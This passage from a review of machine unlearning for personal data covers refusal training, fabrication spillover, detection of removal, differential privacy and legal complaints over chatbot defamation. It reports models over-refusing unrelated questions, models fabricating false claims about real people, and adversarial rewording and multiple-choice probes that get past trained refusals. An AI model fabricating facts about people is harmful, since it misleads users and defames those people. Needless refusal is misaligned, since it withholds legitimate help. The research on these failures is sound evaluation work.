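The paper reports costs of 1.235 and 0.499 for the first two counterfactual methods on Llama, but calculating them from its own rates gives 1.09 and 0.47, the values shown here. The ranking is the same with either set of values.

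All three counterfactual methods lowered the rate on both models, and on Llama the drop was about five to six times as large as with gradient ascent. Ye and colleagues call this hallucination spillover. They report training times per person, which suggests that they removed people one at a time. If so, training on a false biography of one celebrity was enough to cause the drop.

Refusal training seems to improve Llama, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the model scored higher on HaluEval simply because it declined harmless questions. The improvement vanished on Mistral, where preference training towards refusals lowered the score to 0.715, hardly better than the 0.706 from counterfactual fine-tuning.

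### Fabrication or general damage?

Ye and colleagues define spillover as a rise in the chance that an answer to an unrelated question is wrong. This would include the additional mistakes a model makes because it has lost unrelated knowledge, even if its tendency to fabricate has not increased.

On Mistral, gradient ascent and counterfactual fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the retain set by almost the same amount, 0.241 and 0.235. But the non-hallucination rate fell by 0.047 after gradient ascent and by 0.113 after counterfactual fine-tuning, so general damage doesn't seem to explain all of the larger drop. Training on falsehoods can't be the only cause of such drops either, because preference training towards refusals lowered the rate by 0.104 with a smaller loss of accuracy on the retain set.

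The benchmark, *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), contains 35,000 examples, mostly for testing whether a model can recognise a hallucination in text it is given. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they calculated a rate from these examples. If they used the recognition task, their results show that counterfactual tuning makes a model worse at spotting falsehoods, but not that it makes the model produce more of them.

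Trivia scores suggest a milder effect. Llama scored 47.5 on TriviaQA after a separate run of counterfactual fine-tuning by Ye and colleagues. Jin and colleagues had measured 53.5 for the same model before unlearning.

The comparison may also be unfair to AltPO, because Ye and colleagues may have tested it without a retain loss, which its designers rely on to keep fabrication from spreading. Their description of AltPO doesn't mention one, and they built on the code of Jin and colleagues, whose benchmark provides no retain text.

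HaluEval covers general topics, so the score of 0.454 doesn't measure how often the model fabricates about the removed celebrity. Forget-set accuracy doesn't measure this either, since false answers, refusals and gibberish can all lower it.

### One person, two birthplaces

Ye and colleagues trace much of the damage to contradictions among the invented texts. If a model writes hundreds of false passages about the novelist Stephen King independently of one another, he may be born in Beijing in one and in Tokyo in another. Separate changes to his father and grandfather can also conflict indirectly, by producing an impossible family tree.

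They looked for the effect in the gradients. Each training passage pulls the model's parameters in some direction, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When it is negative, learning one passage undoes some of the model's progress on the other. Fewer than 10 per cent of pairs of true passages about a person had negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the pairs of invented ones.

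They then built a consistent set. A language model extracted a person's attributes, replaced them with false ones that fitted together, and wrote 500 passages from the new profile. A program discarded any passage that departed from the profile. Negative pairs almost disappeared, and the average similarity rose to 0.69. Some of the rise may come from repetition, since all 500 passages restate the same profile.

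Ye and colleagues trained Llama on different mixtures of consistent and conflicting passages. The retain costs below assume the same starting accuracies as in their main comparison:

| Share of consistent passages | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

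Full consistency made the model forget much more for about the same damage. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the training. The forget-set column supports this, but the 90 per cent mixture did nearly as little damage on the retain set as the fully consistent set. Training settings seem to matter more than consistency, because the same method with conflicting passages did damage of 0.80 here and 1.30 in the main comparison. Even at 0.65, the damage is more than twice that of gradient ascent.

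The consistent model was not tested on HaluEval, so it is unknown whether removing the contradictions reduces the spillover. Two other tests give little reason to expect that it does. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, barely changed, from 0.510 to 0.513, and the TriviaQA score fell from 47.5 to 44.1.

Consistency could also make matters worse for the removed person. AltPO uses conflicting answers to keep the model uncertain, and Liu and colleagues got their model to respond that it didn't know by averaging predictions over 20 incompatible identities. They did this before training, so the model had one stable target instead of conflicting passages. A consistent set of replacements gives the model one false biography, with the same wrong birthday for Ilse in all 500 passages, and the model would probably learn to state that date confidently.

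## Can unlearning be paired with reliable refusal?

A developer who removes Ilse's birthday and wants the model to refuse reliably must meet four requirements. The date must be gone from the model. When asked for the date, the model must say that it doesn't know. It must give the same answer when the user rewords or repeats the question. It must also still answer questions about everything else. Several methods meet two or three of these requirements, but experiments so far haven't shown any method meeting all four.

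Chen and colleagues call the goal "honest ignorance" and define it in measurable terms. The model's abstention rate should approach 100 per cent on the forget set and zero on the retain set. When a test forces the model to pick an option, its choices should give no usable clue to the right answer. Its general performance should stay the same.

### Refusal fine-tuning

The most direct approach is to train the refusals. The developer pairs each forget-set question x with a refusal y′, drawn at random from about 100 phrases such as "I don't know", and minimises the ordinary prediction loss:

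loss = −log π(y′ | x)

Questions about Ilse look much like questions about anyone else, so the model easily learns to refuse those too. Yuan and colleagues found that the usual retain loss does little to stop this, because it keeps up the probability of the original answers, which refusal training hardly lowers. Refusals do take probability from other responses, but the drop can be concentrated in an answer's first token, while the measure averages over all its tokens, each predicted from the correct tokens before it. If every token of a 20-token answer starts with a probability of 95 per cent, and refusal training cuts only the first to 1 per cent, the average is still about 90 per cent.

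Yuan and colleagues therefore added an answer-preservation loss for retain-set questions. If r is the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of the original answer, the loss is

loss = (1/β) · log(1 + r^β)

Training lowers the loss by making the refusal less likely and the original answer more likely. The strength of this adjustment is r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the refusal's probability divided by the original answer's. At β = 1, the strength is 0.01 when the answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal and 0.5 when the two are equally likely. The loss therefore acts mainly when refusals start to spread. Refusal training with this loss is called IDK+AP.

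They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same real people as the maximum-entropy method:

| Method | Utility on other people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51.1% |
| Refusal training, usual retain loss | 0.00 | 0.82 | 24.8% |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 33.6% |

The utility score is a harmonic mean, so it drops to zero if any one of its parts does. Even so, the model in the middle row treats questions about other people almost exactly like questions about the people it was trained to refuse. IDK+AP largely fixes this, but its trivia score is still a third lower than the original model's. Yuan and colleagues suspect the score drops because TriviaQA's short questions resemble those in the forget set.

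IDK+AP also needs plenty of retained examples. When the researchers removed TOFU's invented authors a tenth at a time, the model's overall utility fell to nearly zero once 90 per cent were gone. The model still answered questions about the remaining authors but did badly on general knowledge. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set largely prevented this.

### Refusals over intact knowledge

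Gu and colleagues found that a model can refuse questions about hazardous biology while retaining the knowledge to answer them. After IDK+AP, their eight-billion-parameter model declined 15.0 per cent of free-form questions, up from 5.9 per cent. But it answered 70.7 per cent of multiple-choice questions on the same material correctly, compared with 71.1 per cent before, so it had lost almost none of that knowledge. It also dropped most of its refusals when the researchers asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and refused both times on only 5.3 per cent of the questions.

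This fits what Yuan and colleagues saw in the token probabilities. If refusal training changes little beyond the opening words of a response, a list of options can bypass the refusal. A model that would answer "I don't know" when asked for Ilse's birthday might still pick 9 March from a choice of five dates.

Two details of the experiment weaken the comparison with Yuan and colleagues. First, the training refusals included sentences such as "I'm not able to discuss topics related to biological warfare or bioterrorism", which state a policy and don't claim ignorance. If a model declines on those grounds and then says it isn't sure that it doesn't know the answer, its responses are consistent, but it fails the follow-up test. Second, the appendix describes ordinary fine-tuning on refusals mixed with general questions and doesn't mention the answer-preservation loss. Neither detail affects the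 multiple-choice result.

Gu and colleagues next tried refusal training on a Zephyr model that had already unlearned the biology with RMU, the method that scrambles internal activations. Little of the biology remained in this version, RMU+IDK. It declined 63.4 per cent of questions at first, but only 26.2 per cent after the follow-up.

### Steering towards a state of not knowing

Their own method, ReVa, trains the model's activations instead of its words. It works as follows.

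1. Unlearn the content with RMU or its variant BLUR.
2. Ask the unlearned model 20 questions that it can't answer, with an instruction to admit uncertainty. One asks how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois.
3. Record the activations at the last token before each response begins, and average them over the 20 questions. This gives one vector r per layer.
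4. Train the model further so that its activations on forget-set text move towards r at a chosen layer. A heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text protects other knowledge.

The forget loss is RMU's, with r in place of the random direction:

loss = average over the tokens of a forget-set text of ‖M(t) − c·r‖²

Because r is a plain average, it also contains whatever else the 20 prompts have in common, such as the instruction to be honest.

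| Model | Declined at first | Still declining after the follow-up | Share of refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU+IDK | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU+ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR+ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

With ReVa, the model refuses no more often than with refusal training, but its refusals are much more robust. RMU+ReVa got 30.6 per cent of the multiple-choice biology questions right, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and kept its general knowledge. ReVa took about six minutes to train, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

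The follow-up test may overstate how well it does, though. The model had to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was sure that it didn't know, and "Yes" counted as maintaining its answer. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues asked the models whether their own answers to common-sense questions were reasonable. RMU+IDK answered yes 83 per cent of the time, RMU+ReVa 91 per cent and BLUR+ReVa 95 per cent, the same order as in the table. A general tendency to answer "Yes" could therefore explain some of the difference.

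A longer test avoids this problem by rewording the question over five rounds. ReVa's rejection rate fell by about a fifth from each round to the next, from 64.0 per cent to 51.5, 41.2, 31.8 and finally 25.5 per cent. Gu and colleagues ran this test only on ReVa, so it can't be compared with refusal training. Since little of the biology remained, most of the answers that replaced these refusals were probably wrong. A model trained with IDK+AP alone is more likely to reveal the real answer when it stops refusing.

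Multiple-choice questions remain a weakness. When "I don't know" was one of five options, RMU+ReVa picked it 7.2 per cent of the time according to one table in the paper and 3.2 per cent according to another. So a model that declines most open questions will nearly always guess when given a list of answers. RMU+IDK picked "I don't know" 19.3 per cent of the time, about the 20 per cent expected from random choice.

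ReVa also failed when the researchers applied it to the original model without unlearning first. The model refused only 2.4 per cent of questions, and its accuracy was 64.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that unlearning has to come first, but the training changed almost nothing, so it may have been too weak to alter an intact model. These experiments all used the WMDP biology benchmark, so they don't show whether ReVa would work for personal facts such as someone's birthday.

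### Refusals without refusal examples

Two other methods produce refusals, or something like them, without any refusals in the training data. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* describes DF-MCQ, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly across the possible answers to questions about a person. The model writes 20 passages about the person, then turns them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody has to mark the right answers. Training then applies the maximum-entropy method's loss to only the option letters instead of every token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't push the model towards gibberish. A second loss keeps the model's choices unchanged on questions about 100 celebrities.

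Llama-3.1-8B then refused 92.7 per cent of free-form questions about people from Wikipedia, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 88.2 per cent. The same Llama model refused only 9.2 per cent with a version of Liu and colleagues' name-substitution method, although they had reported over 90 per cent on an older Llama model. Such large differences between set-ups are a reason to be careful with any single refusal rate.

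The method can evidently produce refusals, but someone has to look for the settings that work. After each pass through the training data, the researchers asked the model for a passage about the person, and they adjusted the learning rate until it replied that it had no information. Qwen also needed more trainable parameters.

DF-MCQ's unlearning still worked fairly well when the model was not allowed to refuse. On five-option questions about the removed people, the unlearned model's accuracy was 18.9 per cent, just under chance, compared with 74.3 per cent for the original model. DF-MCQ trains on this format, so yes-or-no questions are a better test. The unlearned model answered yes to 78 per cent of true statements, but also to between 58 and 75 per cent of false ones, depending on the set. That gap may reflect some leftover knowledge, but the test had only 23 true statements.

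The other method, attention shifting, comes from *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*. It sets a target by multiplying the attention on each fact-bearing word by 1 − λ, where λ is the suppression strength, and then rescaling all the attention weights to add up to one. Training adjusts small added modules until the model's attention matches these target weights. A second loss strengthens attention to important words in retained text.

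The rescaling helps explain why fabrication stopped only near λ = 0.99. If fact-bearing words initially receive 80 per cent of the attention, they still receive 44 per cent after rescaling at λ = 0.8, which is plenty for the model to construct a wrong answer. At λ = 0.99, they receive about 4 per cent.

The paper doesn't give a refusal rate at that strength. Besides "Nobody knows", the model's outputs include a sentence about an author's birth that stops before giving the date. The method is better at preventing fabrication than at getting the model to admit ignorance. The paper describes the method as suppressing behaviour and says traces of the knowledge may remain in the model.

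### Separate training for forgetting and refusing

Chen and colleagues designed their method, FASD, around the problem that refusals can hide knowledge. It trains a model that reads images and text on three objectives at once:

- A loss like that of NPO suppresses only the words that carry the answer. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it acts on the name and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
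- For refusals, the model writes its own response, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token. The copy has an instruction that the information is unavailable, so it favours admissions of ignorance.
- For retained people, the frozen copy sees the correct answer instead, and the model learns to match its predictions.

The second objective needs a safeguard because, if the response already contains "Jasper", the frozen copy tends to continue with "Norwood" despite its instruction, which would teach the name again. FASD therefore sets the probability of "Norwood" to zero and scales up the probabilities of the other tokens. For example, if "Norwood" had a probability of 60 per cent, the others are multiplied by 2.5.

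The resulting models acknowledged their ignorance almost perfectly. The multiple-choice results, for questions about the removed people and for altered versions of those questions, are less tidy:

| Model | Acknowledgement (out of 5) | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy on altered versions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.00 | 49.2% → 1.7% | 49.2% → 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.42 | 61.7% → 5.0% | 60.8% → 40.0% |
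| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.00 | 51.7% → 19.2% | 41.7% → 35.8% |

An accuracy of 1.7 per cent is far below what guessing would give, which suggests the recoverable "anti-knowledge" that Chen and colleagues themselves warn against. The last column suggests the opposite failure, since LLaVA got the top score for acknowledging its ignorance but lost only about six points on the altered questions.

### Learning where to stop refusing

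*Learning to Refuse* (2024) focuses on getting a model to refuse questions about certain people while still answering questions about others. It trains the model on refusals that name the person and on extra examples that help it generalise. On the paper's benchmark of real people, the method's average score across both goals was 5.65 points higher than that of the best alternative.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They begin with a short round of refusal fine-tuning, since a model that never refuses can't earn a reward for it. GPT-4o-mini then rewrites the forget-set questions with another name, such as J.K. Rowling in place of Stephen King. These are the boundary questions. The reward has two halves in each case:

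- On a forget-set question, the model earns 0.5 for a recognised refusal phrase and 0.5 for mentioning the person's name.
- On a boundary question, it earns 0.5 for not refusing and 0.5 if its answer overlaps enough with the original model's answer.

They tested RULE on famous people with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later added a replay step, which stores the questions that earn low rewards early in training and reuses them. The scores measure word overlap with the right answers, so the forget score should be low and the retain score high.

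| Version | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| RULE with replay | 24.2 | 74.1 |
| RULE without boundary questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

Boundary questions are essential. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with questions about unrelated people, the retain score collapsed. They attribute this to the model refusing every question, but its responses about the removed people also scored only 25.4 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 73.4 after refusal fine-tuning alone. Fluent refusals would score higher, so the model had probably also started to produce broken text.

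However, the boundary questions don't undo the damage from the initial refusal training. That step lowered retained knowledge by 10 points, and the reinforcement learning lowered it by nearly 4 more. Replay recovered only 0.4 points here, but in a test on the Harry Potter books it raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2.

RULE's forget score also depends on how the user asks, rising from 16.8 for plain questions to 38.3 for adversarial ones designed to get around a refusal. The reward doesn't measure whether the knowledge is gone, so the model may still have some of it even when it refuses to answer.

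*ASRU* (2026) applies a similar two-stage design to models that read images. It first steers the model's activations towards refusal, which also makes the model refuse some questions about people it was meant to remember. It then uses reinforcement learning on retained examples that closely resemble the removed ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it scored between 2.1 and 3.0 out of 5 for acknowledging ignorance, well above NPO but well below FASD.

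### Near misses

Most of these studies don't show how much of the lost performance is over-refusal, because a drop in word overlap could also come from forgotten facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts refusals directly. Its method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" about removed topics. The test used 400 questions about neighbouring topics, each asked in ten wordings. The model refused 3.4 per cent of the time, and another 0.8 per cent of its outputs were repeated fragments of a refusal.

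Refusal rates varied widely around the average, from 0.5 per cent on space missions to 9.0 per cent on subjects close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. For about one question in eight, the model refused at least one of the ten wordings. The questions came from the retain set used in training, so the refusal rate could be higher for neighbours outside that set.

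For DF-MCQ, the near misses were questions drawn from the removed person's Wikipedia page but not about that person. One example was where to find Rantzau, the birthplace of the removed Wilhelm Wattenbach. Free-form answers to such questions were as good as before, with an overlap of 60.5 against 59.6, but multiple-choice accuracy fell from 76.7 to 63.2 per cent. Over-refusal is unlikely to explain that drop, since the test compares the probabilities of the option letters. The flattening probably spread to questions it wasn't meant for.

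Attention shifting seems to do little harm to the model's remaining knowledge. After it removed information about five invented authors, accuracy on other invented authors rose from 70 to 76 per cent, and accuracy on general knowledge fell from 83 to 80 per cent. In one example, the model lost the details of an author's birth but retained the fact that he attended literary workshops. Gu and colleagues tested ReVa on general knowledge but don't report a separate result for harmless biology, where over-refusal would be most likely.

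None of these tests involved two people with the same name. RULE would probably do badly on such a test, because its boundary questions differ from the forget-set questions mainly in the name, which trains the model to refuse based on the name. If a violinist were also called Ilse Tarnbrook, the model would probably refuse to discuss her too. Name-aware refusal has the same weakness. Training on questions about namesakes could help, but only if the question contains enough detail to tell the two people apart.

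### A listed topic or a likely mistake

Nearly all of these methods teach a model to refuse a listed topic. Calibrated refusal depends on something else, namely whether the model's answer would probably be right. The two agree on easy cases and differ on the others:

| Question | Refusal by topic | Calibrated refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse's birthday, fully removed | declines | declines |
| Ilse's birthday, still recoverable | declines and hides the date | answers and reveals the date |
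| Einstein's birthday | answers | answers |
| Birthday of an obscure person not on the list | may invent a date | declines |

Calibrated refusal alone can't protect Ilse if the unlearning is incomplete, and refusal by topic doesn't prevent fabrication on other topics. A developer who wants both protections needs a model that declines when it is unsure of the answer or when the question is about a removed topic.

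Some of the training objectives work against calibration. RULE rewards a model for not refusing boundary questions and for repeating the original model's answers, even if those were fabricated. Chen and colleagues want abstention on the retain set to approach zero. But even before any unlearning, their smallest model correctly answered only 42 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about retained people, and a calibrated model would decline some of those questions.

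One result hints at a broader effect. RULE raised a truthfulness score from 36.4 to 50.5, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the model becoming better at declining unfamiliar questions. The model could instead have become more cautious in general. Telling these apart would require checking whether the extra refusals fall on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

Among the closest work from 2026, *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) uses refusal calibration in models that unlearn several image concepts one after another. It multiplies the refusal signal by a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the input resembles a removed concept. This reduces needless refusals, but the score measures the input's topic, not the model's uncertainty.

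*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports calibration error on 200 true and false statements. Temperature scaling reduced it from 0.144 to 0.062 for Qwen3.5-27B but barely changed it for Gemma4-31B, from 0.077 to 0.075. The scaling was meant to produce reliable probabilities for judging which facts a model still holds. The figures don't show whether an unlearned model declines to answer when it should.

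*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) comes nearest to the second row of the table. It trains small classifiers, called probes, to recognise forget-set content from a model's internal activations, one on the original model and one on the unlearned model. If both probes are confident and agree, the knowledge has probably survived and the system abstains. On a Llama model unlearned with RMU, this worked much better than abstaining whenever the model's predictions were uncertain, because its predictions about leftover knowledge were often confident. However, the system has to keep the original model to run the first probe. Yuan and colleagues object on privacy grounds to keeping the original parameters, and in Ilse's case the developer would still have her birthday.

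A direct test of calibration would ask an unlearned model about removed people, well-known people and people it never learned about, and apply Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers at several thresholds. Gekhman and colleagues cut errors sharply by training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, and a developer could do the same after unlearning. The developer would have to select those questions using the unlearned model's answers, because the original model would get Ilse's birthday right.

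## Does refusing to discuss a removed person reveal the removal?

Suppose a model has completely lost Ilse's birthday and answers "I don't know" when asked for it. A neighbour asks it for the birthdays of twenty other villagers and gets a date for each, most of them invented. The single refusal suggests that Ilse had her details removed. If the model had said "21 August", the removal would have stayed hidden, but the neighbour would now believe a false date. On a more serious question, a false answer could defame Ilse.

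How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model declines to answer questions about everyone else. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people about whom little text exists, the developer has removed 100, and the model always declines to discuss those 100.

| How often the model declines about the others | Refusals about the others | Chance that a refusal concerns a removed person |
|---|---|---|
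| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 90% | 89,910 | 0.1% |

The Polish models that almost never declined, even for made-up names, would belong near the top row. If a model usually answers "I don't know" when asked about obscure people, the same answer about a removed person is much less revealing, and the model also fabricates less.

### Detecting removal from the answers

Before researchers studied the problem in chatbots, *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) found that removing an example from a machine-learning model could reveal that the example had been there. Its attack for detecting removed examples reached a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls this a Streisand effect, because a difference in behavior between an unlearned model and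 a retrained one can reveal what the developer removed.

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell that a language model had undergone unlearning. They trained a classifier to distinguish the responses of original models from those of versions unlearned with NPO or RMU. Some questions concerned the removed hazardous knowledge, and others came from a general knowledge test. The classifier could exceed 90 per cent accuracy even on the unrelated questions, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

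That figure probably doesn't hold for every model when the classifier sees only text. Chen, Pal and colleagues found the traces especially clear in the model's internal activations, which ordinary users can't see. Knowing that a model has unlearned something doesn't identify Ilse, but they also found that responses to questions about the removed content were clearly distinguishable.

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could tell what a model had unlearned. They used gradient difference to make each copy of Llama-2-7B forget one question and its answer, and checked that the new answers were different but plausible. In the test, which they call *FUMA*, GPT-4 read a model's answers to five questions and guessed which one had been unlearned. It was right 22.5 per cent of the time, against 20 per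 cent for random guessing. When all five questions concerned the same person and GPT-4 could pick three, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for random guessing. A different method, which used the model's parameters, found the removed question 99 per cent of the time. Plausible wrong answers therefore hid the removal fairly well from people who could only read the answers, but hardly at all from anyone who could download the model.

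Refusals hid the removal much less effectively. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026), refusals alone were enough to identify the removed person or relationship in every test with a single target. A refusal can also confirm sensitive information contained in the question. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses only when a user mentions the two together, the refusal discloses the link.

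They doubt that varying the wording of refusals would help much, and refusing more widely makes the model less useful. They recommend "behavioural indistinguishability", meaning that outsiders can't tell from the responses whether a question falls within the removed content. One of their results suggests how a model might get closer to this. The signal was weakest in a Gemma model unlearned with LUNAR, which, like ReVa, steers activations towards a state of not knowing. The model's refusals about the removed author resembled those about anything unfamiliar.

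### Proof of deletion without a public trace

Ilse might also want evidence that the developer honoured her request. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) point out that such evidence can conflict with secrecy, because a change in the model large enough to prove deletion may also be visible to users. To prove deletion, they compare the original model with the unlearned one. If removed answers have become much less probable and retained answers have not, the developer can show that the unlearning affected the right data.

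They measured an outsider's advantage on a scale from 0 for guessing to 0.5 for perfect detection. Across eleven unlearning methods, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They then put a filter in front of the model:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. Software calculates how much less probable the unlearned model finds that answer.
3. If the gap is too large, the software discards the draft, bars its content words and has the original model write another.

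The filter brought the advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method, which was a large improvement for the most detectable methods but no improvement for the least detectable ones.

The design seems likely to encourage fabrication. If a user asked for Ilse's birthday, the original model would draft "9 March" and the software would reject it. With those words barred, the next draft would most likely be another date. Tiwary and colleagues measured whether removed names and details reappeared, but not whether the new answers were true. The design also requires the developer to keep the original model.

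### What differential privacy allows a refusal to reveal

DP limits how much Ilse's newsletter can change the refusal rate, just as it limits correct recall. At a strict ε = 0.1, a rate of 10 per cent without the newsletter must stay between 9.0 and 11.1 per cent with it.

The limit also applies to what an observer can conclude. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the newsletter was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 9. A refusal can multiply those odds by at most e^ε:

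| Privacy budget ε | Neighbour's belief after a refusal, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |

These limits assume a negligible δ and a single record about Ilse. Asking a thousand questions doesn't raise them, because the guarantee covers everything anyone can compute from the finished model.

### A blocked list compared with a general rule

A list of blocked names breaks this guarantee. Suppose the developer lists only people whose data it found and removed, and the software always refuses to discuss them. Had the newsletter never existed, Ilse wouldn't be on the list, and the system would answer questions about her 90 per cent of the time. With the newsletter, it never answers. The definition would then require

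0.90 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

which is false for every ε, however large, unless δ is at least 0.90. Training the underlying model privately doesn't help, because the list is a second route by which her record affects the output.

The developer could let anyone join the list, including people who were never in the data. A refusal would then reveal that Ilse had asked to join, but not that the model was ever trained on her newsletter. Someone escaping a stalker may want to hide the request too.

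A general rule can protect both facts. Suppose the software counts the documents that mention a name, adds random noise and declines to discuss the person if the result is below 20. If each document mentions one person, noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1 gives the rule a privacy budget of ε = 1. The software must draw noise once for every name, including names that appear in no document, and reuse it, because a user could average out fresh noise by asking repeatedly.

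| Situation | Refusal rate, blocked list | Refusal rate, general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse, never in the data | 10% | over 99.99% |
| Ilse, newsletter in the data | 10% | over 99.99% |
| Ilse, newsletter removed at her request | 100% | over 99.99% |
| Someone in 19 documents | 10% | 82% |
| Someone in 20 documents | 10% | 50% |
| Former mayor in 300 documents | 10% | almost 0% |

Under the general rule, the chance that the system answers about Ilse is about one in a billion with no documents about her and three in a billion with one. The ratio is e, the largest that ε = 1 permits. The neighbour learns only that little text exists about Ilse, which is true of most people in the village.

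The counts use the training data a second time, so their privacy budget adds to the model's. If the model was trained at ε = 2 and the counts use ε = 1, the whole system has ε = 3. A rule based only on the private model's own confidence would not add to the budget, but that confidence may not reliably indicate which answers are wrong. Either way, the system withholds correct information about people who would like to be found, such as a bookbinder looking for customers.

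The rule also can't hide the removal of someone well known. If the developer removes all 300 documents about the mayor, the system switches from answering to declining, and anyone who remembers the newspaper coverage can guess why. DP offers little help either, because 300 records together can have a very large effect.

### Invented facts about real people

The fabrications that have led to legal complaints come from ordinary chatbots and are not known to result from DP or unlearning. They still show how a false answer can harm the person it is about and how companies react.

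In its first complaint about ChatGPT, in April 2024, the European digital-rights group noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb then complained to the Austrian data protection authority, as it announced in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*.

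noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web when asked about people, and it stopped repeating the story. noyb objects that the false information may still be inside the model.

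Unlearning would have had little to remove here, since no known document contained the murder story. DP wouldn't have ruled out the story either, because it ensures only that a model is about as likely to invent it with Holmen's record in the training data as without it.

### Accuracy and erasure

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions such as freedom of expression.

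Removing "9 March" may satisfy Ilse's erasure request, but if the model then outputs "21 August", the developer may breach its duty to keep personal data accurate. Blocking her name stops the false answer but doesn't erase any data. noyb argues that blocking isn't enough, because the regulation covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users. It also argues that warning users about possible mistakes doesn't remove the duty of accuracy.

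Whether an invented statement is personal data remains disputed. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A plain birth date would presumably appear factual. They also report that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over the Holmen complaint by October 2026, so the case that might settle the question was still with a regulator.

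### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever certain names came up. 404 Media found that typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a conversation produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Willison (2024) listed three more names, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and noted that OpenAI's service for developers was unaffected. A report reproduced by the AI Incident Database attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names were therefore on a blocklist, and the model itself may have kept any information it had about these people and any tendency to fabricate claims about them.

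Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue after ChatGPT claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery in a scandal he had actually exposed. According to TechSpot, OpenAI eventually agreed to filter the false statements. Turley, a law professor, complained that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him. Willison observed that many of the blocked people had made such complaints.

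The filter probably prevented ChatGPT from making false statements about the people whose names it blocked. But ChatGPT gave an unusual error for a handful of names while discussing almost everyone else, so users soon compiled a list of the blocked names and worked out what many of the people had in common. The filter also blocked answers about anyone else called David Mayer, until OpenAI lifted the restriction on that name. Training ChatGPT to say "I don't know" about thinly documented people wouldn't have covered Turley, who appears regularly in the news.

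### What courts have decided

Courts have mostly dealt with defamation, where the outcomes so far are mixed. Yam News (2026), in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦*, followed five disputes up to mid-November 2026, and none had produced a judgment against an AI company:

- **Walters v. OpenAI:** ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters had proved neither negligence nor harm.
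- **Starbuck v. Meta:** The activist Robby Starbuck sued over claims that he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The parties settled in August 2025.
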